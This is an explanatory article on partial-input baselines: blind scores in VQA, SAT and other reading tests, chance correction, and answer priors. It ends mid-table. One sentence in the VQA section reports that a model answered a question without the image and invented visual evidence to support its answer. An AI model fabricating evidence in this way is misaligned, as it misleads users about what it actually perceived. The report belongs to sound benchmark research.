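# Question-only and passage-free baselines in visual question answering and reading comprehension

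## What it means to answer without the image or the passage

Visual question answering and reading comprehension are two common tests of artificial intelligence systems. A system answers questions about an image in the first and about a passage of text in the second. Researchers collect thousands of such items into a benchmark and treat a system's accuracy on it as a measure of how well the system sees or reads. Accuracy is weaker evidence of either ability if the system could have answered without using the image or passage. The simplest check is to withhold the image or passage and count how many questions the system still answers correctly.

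One item from the dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *VQA* pairs a photograph of a woman with the question "What is the mustache made of?" The answer is bananas, which is obvious from the photograph but would occur to almost nobody without it. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) describes the format of the Children's Book Test. The passage is twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book, the question is the twenty-first sentence with one word missing, and the system picks the missing word from ten candidates. An invented item might end "The fox crept back into its ____", with "den", "kettle" and "Tuesday" among the candidates. A person who has read none of the story can do rather well on items like this.

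A partial-input baseline is a model or a person that answers with some of the input missing. A question-only baseline gets only the question and any answer options. In reading comprehension, this is called a passage-free baseline. Image-only and passage-only baselines leave out the question instead. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests its models under four conditions: the complete item, the item without its image, the item without its question, and the answer options alone. The blind score is accuracy without the image or passage, the full-input score is accuracy with everything supplied, and the gap is the difference between them in percentage points.

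People can also serve as the baseline. For *OKBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about recent news, annotators guessed each answer before reading the article and got 10% right. After reading it, they all chose the correct option every time.

### A ladder of baselines

Simple guessing can account for part of any blind score. To find out how much, researchers compare the score with those of a series of cruder strategies, each using a little more information than the one before.

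The crudest baseline is uniform guessing. Its expected accuracy, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If the number of options varies, the chance level is found by dividing one by the number of options for each item and averaging the results. Free-form questions offer no options, so their chance level is close to zero.

Another baseline always gives the most common answer in the dataset, which in VQA is "yes". It uses only the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct across the dataset. A more refined version sorts questions by their opening words and gives the most common answer for each type, such as "yes" to "is there" and "2" to "how many". This uses the question-type prior. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report a baseline of this kind, alongside uniform guessing, for VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of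 rooms. Seven of the twelve open models they tested fell below the chance-level baseline even with the video supplied.

The fourth baseline is a model trained on questions alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. Because the model reads past the question's opening words, it can learn that the answer to "What color is the banana?" is usually "yellow", although this is not true of colour questions in general. On VQA, accuracy rose from about 30% for always answering "yes" to about 50% for the best question-only network. Some reading models cannot run without a passage because they choose their answer from its words.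 Kaushik and Lipton gave these models a fake passage of gibberish with the candidate answers scattered through it at random.

The baseline with the most outside knowledge is a large pretrained model asked zero-shot, that is, without any training on examples from the benchmark. It has world knowledge that a model trained only on the benchmark's questions lacks, but it hasn't learned the benchmark's answer patterns, so it will not always score higher. *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of questions about epidemiology documents, includes such a baseline. On the part that tests factual recall, the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.78 with the document to 0.12 without it.

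Two details of procedure can change a blind score considerably, even though this baseline looks like the easiest to run. One is how refusals are scored. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, removed the images from a four-option benchmark and left the text unchanged. One small model, gpt-5-nano, then gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions, while another, Ristretto-3B, did so on only 1.1%. If a scorer counted every unreadable reply as wrong and gpt-5-nano guessed uniformly on the rest, its blind score would be about 8%, far below the 25% chance level, and would reflect its failure to answer more than its knowledge.

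A pretrained model's blind score can also depend on what the prompt tells the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 the same questions without the image, both with no mention that it was missing and with an instruction in which they told the model it was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that the model can draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it isn't told the image is missing. Greater caution after the warning might also explain part of the drop. A blind score from a pretrained model therefore needs to be reported with its prompt.

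### The best possible blind accuracy

How high could any blind answerer go? Suppose it sees only the question q. The best it can do is give, for each q, the answer that is most often right for that q. Its accuracy is then

best blind accuracy = Σ_q P(q) × max_a P(a | q)

where P(q) is the share of items that ask question q, and P(a | q) is the share of those items whose correct answer is a. If the items have answer options, the options belong to q. One minus this quantity is what statisticians call the Bayes error, the error rate that no method can get below with the same information.

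The same formula, with a coarser q, covers baselines that see less of the question. If the answerer sees none of the question, all questions fall into one group, and the formula gives the share of the most common answer. If it sees only the opening words, the sum runs over question types. Splitting a group never lowers the total, because the answerer can still give the same answer to both parts.

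An invented test of 100 questions makes this concrete.

| Opening words | Questions | Commonest answer | Right if always "yes" | Right by question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is there | 40 | yes (80%) | 32 | 32 |
| how many | 30 | 2 (40%) | 0 | 12 |
| what colour | 30 | white (30%) | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 32 | 53 |

Without the image, always answering "yes" scores 32%, and the question-type prior scores 53%. Suppose that ten of the colour questions are about bananas, that eight of those have the answer "yellow", and that the nine "white" answers are all among the other twenty colour questions. A baseline that also uses the noun can answer "yellow" for bananas and "white" for everything else. It gets 17 colour questions right instead of 9, which raises the total score to 61%.

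Evening out the answers overall does not fix such a test, because the answers can still be heavily skewed within each question wording. Suppose 50 questions begin "is there a" and have the answer "yes" 80% of the time, and another 50 begin "is the man" and have the answer "no" 80% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally common across the test, so always saying "yes" scores 50%, but choosing the more common answer for each opening scores 80%. The highest score possible from the question alone depends on the distribution of answers within each wording, P(a | q), rather than the overall distribution, P(a). Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, observing that VQA questions starting "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

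In a real test set, most questions appear only once, word for word, so the most common answer to each is trivially the correct one and the formula's sum comes to 100%. The useful quantity is the sum over the wider population of questions from which the test set came, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can only estimate it from below, by training a blind model on some questions and scoring it on others. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore call their own trained blind score a lower bound on what a stronger model could exploit.

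### Where the right answers come from

A model can answer correctly without the image or passage in five ways. It can guess a common answer, such as "2" on a test where most counts are two. It can use world knowledge when the image would only confirm a known fact, such as how tall a refrigerator is (an example from Brown and colleagues). It can use clues in the answer options, and *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) shows language models reaching high accuracy on multiple-choice items from the options alone. When several questions share a scene or passage, it can find the answer to one question in the wording of another. Finally, it may have memorised test items and their answers from its training data.

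Benchmark builders have long known about some of these shortcuts. Agrawal and colleagues put the ten most popular answers into every list of options in VQA, so that the presence of "yes" and "no" would not reveal a yes/no question. Memorisation is harder to detect from outside. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy, which could mean that test items had leaked into the training data or that the model had learned the dataset's general style.

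The formula's ceiling covers priors, world knowledge and option clues, because all three work through the wording of the item. Clues from other items and memorised items can push a blind score above the ceiling, because the former add text from outside q and the latter supply the answer itself. A high blind score from any source shows that a model could answer without the image or passage, but not that it ignores them when they are present, as *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues. A low blind score doesn't rule out patterns that appear only in the full input.

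### Gap, ratio and chance correction

Suppose a model scores 60% without the image and 80% with it on a yes/no test where random guessing would score 50%. The gap is 20 points. The ratio of the two scores is 60/80, or 75%, but it is a misleading measure of how much of the performance is unrelated to the image, because both scores include the 50% expected from guessing.

Chance correction takes the coin out:

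chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses uniformly on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the formula. When chance is 50%, a blind score of 60% gives k = 0.2, so the model answers a fifth of the questions without guessing and guesses half of the rest correctly. A full-input score of 80% gives k = 0.6. The chance-corrected ratio is 0.2/0.6, or 33%, compared with a plain ratio of 60/80, or 75%.

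Examiners have long corrected people's test scores for guessing. In Spain's national examination for doctors who want specialist training, a right answer earns three marks, a wrong one loses one mark, and a blank earns nothing. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) gives the resulting net score as the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones. With four options and no blanks, dividing that by the number of questions gives the chance-corrected score.

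Asadi and colleagues report the plain ratio and find that, averaged across six benchmarks, leading models keep 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. Random guessing on a yes/no benchmark scores 50%, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80% with the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, computed both ratios for one small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on several image benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks show how much the two ratios can differ.

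| Benchmark | Full input | Blind | Chance | Gap (points) | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 8.4 | 83% | 27% |
| MathVerse (multiple choice) | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 7.1 | 85% | 66% |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.0 | 76% | 0% |
| HallusionBench, chance taken as 0 | 59.8% | 47.5% | 0% | 12.3 | 79% | 79% |
| HallusionBench, chance taken as 50% | 59.8% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 12.3 | 79% | −26% |

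Without the image, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse. The two benchmarks look similar when the difference or ratio between accuracy with and without the image is left uncorrected for chance. On MMVP, where every item has two options, the model's blind accuracy is no better than chance.

The chance correction has its own weaknesses. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions that the model answers in free text, so either 0 or 50% is a defensible chance level, but using 50% instead of 0 changes the ratio from 79% to a negative number. The corrected ratio is also unstable when the full-input score is close to chance, because the denominator is then small. For MMVP, the corrected ratio is zero, with a 95% interval from −42% to 34%. The correction also doesn't remove answer priors. If "yes" is correct on 80% of a yes/no test,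 a model that always answers "yes" gets a chance-corrected score of 0.6 without using the image. Replacing uniform chance with the question-type prior would fix this, but the baseline would then differ between datasets. It is probably safest to report the blind score, the full-input score and the chance level together, since readers can calculate the gap and both ratios from them.

Repeating the blind test also helps, because lucky guesses are unlikely to succeed every time. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Over three blind attempts, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. If those 67 had been two-way questions answered by coin flip, the model would be expected to pass nine or ten of them every time, so there is no sign of a stable set of tasks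 that it could solve blind.

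## SAT reading questions given to students without the passages

Educational testers gave people reading questions without the passages decades before anyone tried this with language models. In 1964 Ralph Preston published a study of how well students could identify correct responses before reading. About ten years later J. Jaap Tuinman examined the questions in five major reading tests for passage dependency, the extent to which a right answer depends on having read the passage. Others tried to design tests with passage-dependent questions. MacKenzie (1981), for example, summarised a story and deleted selected words from the summary for readers of the story to fill in.

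The argument intensified when it extended to the SAT, a test many American colleges use in admissions. The verbal half of the SAT then included a reading task with several multiple-choice questions about each passage. Each question had five options, so the chance level was 20%.

### What students scored

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students the questions without the passages. The 197 students, tested across two experiments, scored well above chance.

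They also found two correlations, which became more contentious than the scores. Students who did better without the passages tended to have higher verbal SAT scores. Items that were harder without the passages also tended to be harder for ordinary test takers. The measure of difficulty for ordinary test takers was equated delta, which rises as an item gets harder and adjusts for differences in ability between groups taking different versions of the test. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

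The correlation with verbal SAT scores is weak support for that conclusion. The verbal score also included vocabulary-heavy questions such as analogies and antonyms, and a student who is good with words will probably do well on those and on reading questions without passages. The correlation between items is stronger support. The questions kept roughly the same order of difficulty when the passages were removed, which would be unlikely if the passages supplied most of what a test taker needed.

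In 1994, when the SAT was changing to a revised version, the SAT-I, Katz and Lautenschlager published percentages for a similar experiment. One group of college students got passages and questions, and another got only questions. FairTest, an advocacy group critical of the test, reports in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) that the questions-only group scored 36% on the old SAT and 43% on the SAT-I. After correction for chance, these scores become 20% and 29%.

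In 1999, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported results from two parallel forms of the revised SAT, each given with and without passages. Students without the passages still did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. An item analysis classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

### The dispute over what the scores mean

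Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT for the College Board. *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (Freedle and Kostin, 1994) defended the reading task. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Freedle and Kostin accepted that students could answer many questions without the passage, but thought it unlikely that students did so when they had the passage.

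Their evidence came from regression, a method they had already used in *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (1991). Researchers take a large set of real test items, with the difficulty of each measured as equated delta, and describe every item and its passage with numbers, such as the count of negatives, the length of the options or the abstractness of the text. A stepwise regression adds these variables one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction of difficulty. They reasoned that if the variables it keeps mostly describe the passage, test takers must have been working with the passage.

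The reply to them by Katz and Lautenschlager, *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), reports that the analysis used 65 predictor variables, 46 for passages and 19 for questions. Passage variables sometimes accounted for more than half of the variance in item difficulty, while question variables contributed little. Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill*, add that only one of the eight significant predictors described the item alone. The other seven described the text or the overlap between text and item, such as words that an answer option shares with the passage. In earlier regressions by other researchers, however, which lacked these overlap variables, the plausibility of the options predicted performance better than the difficulty of the text did.

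Freedle and Kostin later applied the same approach to the short recorded talks in TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* they analysed 337 test items on 69 talks. At least 33% of the variance in difficulty was attributable mainly to features of the talks, and very little to features of the items. They also distinguished levels of construct validity. The lowest requires that features of the text significantly affect difficulty, and a higher level requires that they affect it more than features of the items do.

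Even the higher level does not answer the objection from the blind scores. A regression of this kind explains why some items are harder than others for people who have the passage, but it does not measure how many of them could have answered without it. A passage's characteristics also affect its questions. An abstract passage tends to have abstract questions, which are hard to guess, so "abstractness of the passage" could predict difficulty even if nobody read the passage. The correlation between blind and ordinary item difficulty makes this plausible. A fairer test would be to run the same regression on the scores of students who never saw the passages. If passage variables predicted those scores equally well, their success on ordinary scores would be poor evidence of reading. The passage variables also had more chances to enter the equation, because there were 46 candidates on their side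 and 19 on the other.

In their 1995 work, Katz and Lautenschlager examined the answer options. They argued that without the passage, a wrong option should be at least as attractive as the right one. If all the options were equally attractive, the right one would be the favourite on about one item in five. According to Sorrells and Britton, students without passages preferred the right answer to the wrong ones on more than 60% of the items. This is direct evidence that the items contained clues to their answers, and the regressions do not refute it.

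It still doesn't show what students do in a real examination. Freedle and Kostin suggested checking whether people who score well form a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton had 347 Air Force recruits read 16 passages, eight of them from the SAT, and take both the multiple-choice questions and a test of how the recruits related the main concepts to one another. They compared the answers on the second test with those of experts who had read the same passages. The two tests measured very similar things, which favours Freedle and Kostin. But both also predicted general ability and knowledge of the subject, and a recruit who already knew the subject could have related its concepts sensibly without learning much from the passage.

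### Clues that pass between questions

A set of questions can reveal what a missing passage is about. In an invented example, one question is "Why did the orchard owners at first welcome the railway?" Another is about the author's main purpose, and its options include explaining how cheap transport changed fruit growing, comparing two accounts of a war and defending a theory of painting. Anyone who has read the first question can answer the second without having to guess.

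Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, argued that such clues artificially inflate blind scores. When people had more items available, they guessed a higher percentage correctly without the passage, and the correlation between an item's blind score and its ordinary score also rose. Freedle and Kostin attributed this to people looking for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage. Without it, they build a theme from the questions, and because the mental process is similar, the pattern of difficulty is too. On this account, the correlation that Katz and colleagues had treated as evidence against the test reflects a skill that the test ought to measure. Freedle and Kostin cautiously concluded that the SAT reading task was probably construct-valid.

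A 1991 experiment by Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager fits this account less well. They put the questions in a partly random order to make it harder to combine clues. According to FairTest, students who got the shuffled questions did not score significantly lower than those who got the normal order, and both groups beat chance. The researchers suggested that the students might be drawing on cultural knowledge they shared with the question writers, or on general test-taking skill.

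The two results are compatible if shuffling made clues harder to combine without removing them, since a student may still remember the orchard question three pages later. Reducing the number of questions does remove clues, so it is the better test of whether they matter, and it suggests that they do. They probably do not explain everything, though. Sorrells and Britton cite a finding by Katz and colleagues that information in one item helped with another on 25% of SAT items. Students preferred the right answer on more than 60% of items. If the 25% figure holds for those items, the right answer was the favourite without such help on over a third of all items. However, Freedle and Kostin's pooled theme is broader than a clue in a single question and may explain some of these.

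The digital SAT has shorter passages, which are the subject of the College Board's *SAT Passage Length Research Brief* (2026), and asks only one question about each. Test takers can therefore no longer combine information from several questions on the same text, although a wrong option can still be implausible even without the passage.

### How the students did it, and whether it counts as reading

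In the ETS study *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools sets of questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages. The students then completed a questionnaire about their strategies. They most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with other questions, and working out the main theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options in a set. These strategies were also more likely to produce a right answer than the others listed.

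The 350 students were all high school juniors, according to *Testing Column* (Viadero, 1994), an *Education Week* report. Powers and Wilson compared them with 10,000 others who had taken the new questions with the passages during trials in 1990 and 1991. The group without passages beat chance but scored lower than the other group, by up to 21 percentage points on some items. Even the largest gap is small for a comparison between reading and not reading. The choice of students may partly explain this, because verbally able students without passages are likely to score closer to a broader group with them than average students would. Half of the 350 said that skipping the passage might help if time was short, but most still advised reading it.

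Powers and Wilson leaned towards seeing these strategies as a reading skill, describing the alternatives as less relevant to what the test was meant to measure. Working out a theme from scattered sentences requires understanding those sentences and noticing how they fit together. Powers (1995), in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, reanalysed the same data and found far more similarities than differences between male and female students. The title's term "verbal reasoning" seems a fair name for what the students were doing. But inferring what a passage was probably about is different from finding out what it said, and a student who relies on the most coherent guess would miss questions whose answers depend on an unexpected claim.

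*On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension* argues that all comprehension involves an interaction between the reader's world knowledge and the incoming message. If so, no test can entirely remove prior knowledge from reading, and it may be unreasonable to expect students to score exactly at chance without the passages. The paper nevertheless judges most existing tests unsatisfactory for measuring educational progress or diagnosing reading difficulty. Its distinction between uses seems right, since a college that wants to predict grades may not mind if a reading score partly reflects general verbal ability, but this matters much more to someone trying to find out whether a child can read.

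### Tests that diagnose reading disorders

The Gray Oral Reading Tests are widely used for that second purpose. A child reads a story aloud and then answers questions about it. Keenan and Betjemann (2006) gave people the third edition's multiple-choice questions without the stories. Accuracy was above chance on 56 of the 65 items and higher than 75% on about 16 of them. Accuracy on an item without the story also predicted performance on that item under normal conditions better than other measures of reading proficiency did.

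Keenan and Betjemann then compared children with and without a reading disorder. The two groups did equally well on items that people could answer without the story, but the children with a reading disorder did worse on items that required it. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of item measure different things, and that the first kind does not measure the ability these children lack. A child with a serious reading problem could therefore earn a respectable comprehension score from the items that can be answered without reading the story.

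In response, the test's developers revised all the comprehension questions for the *Gray Oral Reading Tests, Fifth Edition*, and made them open-ended, so a child has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. This removes the clues in the options, but a child can still give a likely answer from world knowledge. If asked what a boy in an unread story did when his dog ran away, most children would say that he looked for it. PAR, which sells the test, therefore goes too far in saying that the format ensures passage dependence. It also says that studies show the new items to be passage-dependent, which is better evidence than the format.

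The Nelson-Denny Reading Test is one of the few tests for adults that use long passages. It has two forms, each with seven passages and 38 five-option questions. Coleman and colleagues (2010) gave the questions without the passages to 253 typical college students and 26 who were at risk of a learning or attention disorder. The typical students answered 44% to 47% of the questions correctly, depending on the form, and the at-risk students answered 41% correctly. Random guessing would average 20%.

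The pattern of right answers suggests that students drew on outside knowledge, which is not the source that Powers and Wilson's students described. Scores were 47% to 57% on science questions but 31% to 37% on humanities questions. Science passages mostly state facts that are true outside the passage, and the test's passages came from high school and college textbooks that some students may have read. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (2024) notes that the Nelson-Denny uses only non-fiction, and cites earlier work in which world knowledge mattered more for understanding expository texts than for stories. The effect of question type was less consistent. On one form, students guessed interpretive questions much better than questions about explicit details, as one might expect if details are harder to infer, but on the other form there was no difference.

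Some people can guess the answers more easily than others because they have more world knowledge. Among 115 undergraduates who took both forms without passages, those scoring above 120 on a measure of verbal comprehension, where 100 is average, got 18 or 19 of the 38 questions right. Those at 100 or below got 13 or 14. Students with a diagnosed learning disability did no worse than the rest. The body that runs the American law school admission test has relied on Nelson-Denny scores in deciding who gets extra time, so an applicant with a reading disorder and a large vocabulary could score too well to qualify.

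### Human blind scores on tests built for machines

Machine learning researchers repeated the experiment with people on their own benchmarks. *STARC* (2020) compares RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese school students, with OneStopQA, a question set introduced in the paper. Participants saw a question and its four options without the passage, chose an answer, and then learned whether it was right. They scored 39.5% on RACE and 32.1% on OneStopQA, against a chance level of 25%. In an earlier experiment, people who had the passage scored 73.3% on RACE.

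The correction for chance makes these scores roughly comparable with those on the older tests, whose questions had five options.

| Test | Chance | Human blind score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, old version | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| SAT-I | 20% | 43% | 29% |
| Nelson-Denny, typical students | 20% | 44–47% | 30–34% |
| RACE | 25% | 39.5% | 19% |
| OneStopQA | 25% | 32.1% | 9% |

Different people took these tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The two lowest rows can be compared more reliably because they come from one experiment. After correction, people guessed about half as well on OneStopQA as on RACE, so the choice of questions and options can greatly change the blind score even when the format stays the same.

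## The 2015 VQA dataset and models that saw only the question

A machine learning model has usually trained on thousands of questions and answers from the same dataset it is tested on, unlike a student who takes a reading test without the passages. With this training, a model can answer many questions in the first version of VQA, which Agrawal and colleagues released in 2015, without ever seeing an image. The dataset was influential, and the annual VQA challenges won a prize for contributions to computer vision in 2025.

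### Collecting the questions and answers

VQA uses 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes that mostly contain several objects. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote three questions about each photograph, or 614,163 in total. Agrawal and colleagues wanted questions that were hard for a computer but easy for a person. In pilot studies, they asked workers for questions that would defeat a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and got the most interesting ones with the robot. In the final instructions, they told workers that the robot could already name objects and recognise scenes, and asked them to "stump this smart robot". Workers also had to write questions that nobody could answer without looking at the picture.

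Ten other workers then looked at the photograph and answered each question in a word or short phrase. People often word such answers differently, so the scoring rule accepts more than one:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly the same answer as the model. Suppose six people say that a wall is "white", three say "tan" and one says "off-white". A model that answers "white" or "tan" gets full marks, and one that answers "off-white" gets a third. The published scores average this over the ten ways of leaving out one person's answer, to put machines on the same footing as people, who have only nine other answers to match.

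The rule inflates the scores of guesses. In their survey *Visual Question Answering*, Kafle and Kanan (2016) calculated that always answering "yes" scores 71% on the yes/no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. On more than 13% of these questions, both "yes" and "no" had enough support for full marks. Choosing between the two at random would therefore score more than 50%, which makes it difficult to correct VQA scores for chance.

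### How the network answers

The best question-only model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the items so far. The model converts each word of the question into a list of 300 numbers, and two LSTM layers process these lists in order. After the last word, the layers' internal state is a list of 2,048 numbers, which another layer compresses to 1,024. A classifier then scores each of the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset, and the model outputs the highest-scoring one.

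The model can thus only choose its answer from the same 1,000 options for every question. These cover 82.67% of the answers people gave in the training and validation data. Training raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Without an image, it can at best learn how often each answer occurs with each question wording, which is the P(a | q) in the formula for the best possible blind accuracy.

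To add the image, Agrawal and colleagues used VGGNet, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. It converts the photograph into 4,096 numbers, which another layer reduces to 1,024. The model multiplies this list by the question's list, number by number, and passes the result to the classifier. Agrawal and colleagues did not update VGGNet while training the rest of the model, so it could not learn to pick out the details needed to answer VQA's questions.

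### Scores with and without the image

The main results are for open-ended questions, where the model gets no list of options.

| Answerer | Information available | Test split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | none | test-dev | 29.66% |
| Question-type prior | opening words | test-dev | 37.54% |
| Two-layer LSTM | question | test-dev | 50.39% |
| Two-layer LSTM with VGGNet | question and image | test-dev | 57.75% |
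| People | question | test-standard | 40.81% |
| People | question and image | test-standard | 83.30% |

Researchers use the test-dev part of the test data while developing a model and the test-standard part for official results. The difference between them probably matters little here, since the full model scored 58.16% on test-standard.

Knowing the opening words of the question adds about 8 points to the score for always answering "yes". The rest of the question adds another 13, and the image adds only 7 more, compared with 42 for people. A model given only the image scored 28.13%, slightly less than always answering "yes".

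People who read a one-sentence caption in place of the image scored 57.47% on a sample of the training questions, almost the same as the full model. But the caption raised people's question-only score by much more than the image raised the model's, since the model could get most of its score from the question alone.

The gap also varies widely by question type. Agrawal and colleagues broke the results down using a simpler network that records which words a question contains and largely ignores their order. It scored 48.09% overall without the image and 52.64% with it.

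| Question starts with | Network, blind | Network, with image | People, blind | People, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is there | 86.50% | 86.37% | 72.48% | 96.43% |
| how many | 43.78% | 40.33% | 30.45% | 86.32% |
| what color | 33.37% | 43.53% | 28.71% | 86.06% |
| what sport | 37.96% | 81.12% | 17.86% | 95.59% |

The image didn't help the network with "is there" or "how many" questions, but for different reasons. On "is there" questions, the network scored 86.50% without the image, so it had little room to improve. On "how many" questions, it got fewer than half right with or without the image. People with the image scored 86.32%, so the photographs contained the answers, but the network failed to extract them. VGGNet's summary describes the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognise a tennis match but not to count the spectators. A small gap between the question-only and full-input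 scores can therefore mean either that the questions are easy to guess or that the model extracts too little from the image.

### Why the network guessed better than people

Without the image, the LSTM scored almost 10 points more than people did. Unlike the people, it had trained on hundreds of thousands of VQA questions. People can guess from common sense that a photograph might show two, three or four dogs, but not that "2" makes up 26% of VQA's numerical answers. On yes/no questions, people without the image scored 67.60%, less than the 70.81% for always answering "yes".

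The instructions to the blind workers also limited their score. Agrawal and colleagues told them that nobody could answer correctly without the scene, and asked for a plausible answer, one that another person who couldn't see the scene would accept as possibly correct. They wanted such answers partly to use as wrong options in a multiple-choice version of the test. A worker who wrote "3" for the number of dogs had followed the instructions. If the workers had tried to give the likeliest answer, they would probably have scored higher than 40.81%.

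A second dataset, *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015), largely avoids this problem. It contains multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs, with four options per question and no yes/no questions. It is named after its seven question words: what, where, when, who, why, how and which. Groups of five people guessed the answers without seeing the images, and the option most of the group chose was counted as the answer. People scored 35.3% this way, against a chance level of 25%, while an LSTM given only the question and options scored 46.2%. With the image, people scored about 96%.

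Zhu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's lead to the answer priors it learned from the training set, and the scores for individual question words support this explanation. The LSTM led by 30 points on "when" questions, scoring 69.3% to people's 39.3%, but by only 5 points on "why" questions, people's best category at 43.9%. Most of the photographs show daytime scenes, so anyone who has seen the training answers would choose "during the daytime". Questions about why someone is doing something depend more on common sense, which people already have. When asked what kind of stuffed animal one photograph showed, people guessed a monkey, while the model correctly chose a teddy bear.

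### Where the priors come from

Some of VQA's answer frequencies reflect the world. Kafle and Kanan found 73 instances of the question "What color are the trees?", and the majority answer was "green" for 70 of them. Other frequencies probably reflect which photographs are in COCO. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", though tennis surely makes up a smaller share of the sport that people play.

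A third source is that workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. Goyal and colleagues give the example "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", which people ask only when there is one. A model that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions.

Suppose, for example, that 2,000 of 100,000 photographs contain a clock tower. Workers ask "Is there a clock tower?" about one in ten of these photographs and one in 5,000 of the rest. That gives 200 questions with the answer "yes" and about 20 with the answer "no". "Yes" is then the right answer to 91% of these questions, even though only 2% of the photographs contain a clock tower.

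Instructing workers to write only questions that need the image could not prevent this. "Is there a clock tower?" meets that requirement, because nobody can tell from the words whether a particular photograph contains one. The pattern appears only across many questions, and each worker saw only a few.

Questions written while looking at an image can also favour "no". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) examined the yes/no questions about VQA's 50,000 clipart scenes. For the 22 test questions that began "are there leaves on", always answering "no" scored 98.18%. Plenty of trees in the scenes had leaves, but people thought to ask only when the leaves were missing. They ask about what they find worth mentioning, which may be an object's presence or its absence.

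Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of this a model can learn from the first few words. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67% on the clipart questions. Giving the most common answer for each question's first four words scored 75.11%, and a neural network that read the whole question scored 78.90%. The first four words account for more than 60% of the network's improvement on always saying "yes". Some of this improvement comes from the clipart library rather than the workers' habits. The library had no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

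Estimates of a prior can vary with the data and the counting method. Goyal and colleagues report that "2" correctly answers 39% of "how many" questions, while Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, put the figure at 31% in the training set. Either figure makes "2" the obvious guess. Two later versions of the dataset, VQA v2 and VQA-CP, were attempts to stop such guesses from succeeding.

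Question writers can also give away the answer by describing the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, one question mentioned a "muddy channel" and "rescue workers", which narrowed down what could have happened. GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly in one of its attempts without the image, and invented visual evidence to support its answer.

### Visual7W and its answer options

The answer options in multiple-choice questions add further clues. For Visual7W, workers saw the question and the correct answer but not the photograph, and wrote three plausible wrong answers. These wrong answers were imagined, whereas the correct ones describe real photographs. *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017) warns that learning algorithms can exploit shortcuts in such datasets, and proposes ways to generate the wrong options automatically.

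Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, showed how much a model can infer from the answer options. Their network takes an image, a question and one of the four options, and estimates the probability that the three belong together. It then chooses the option with the highest probability. They also trained versions without some of these inputs.

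| Model | Input | Accuracy on Visual7W |
|---|---|---|
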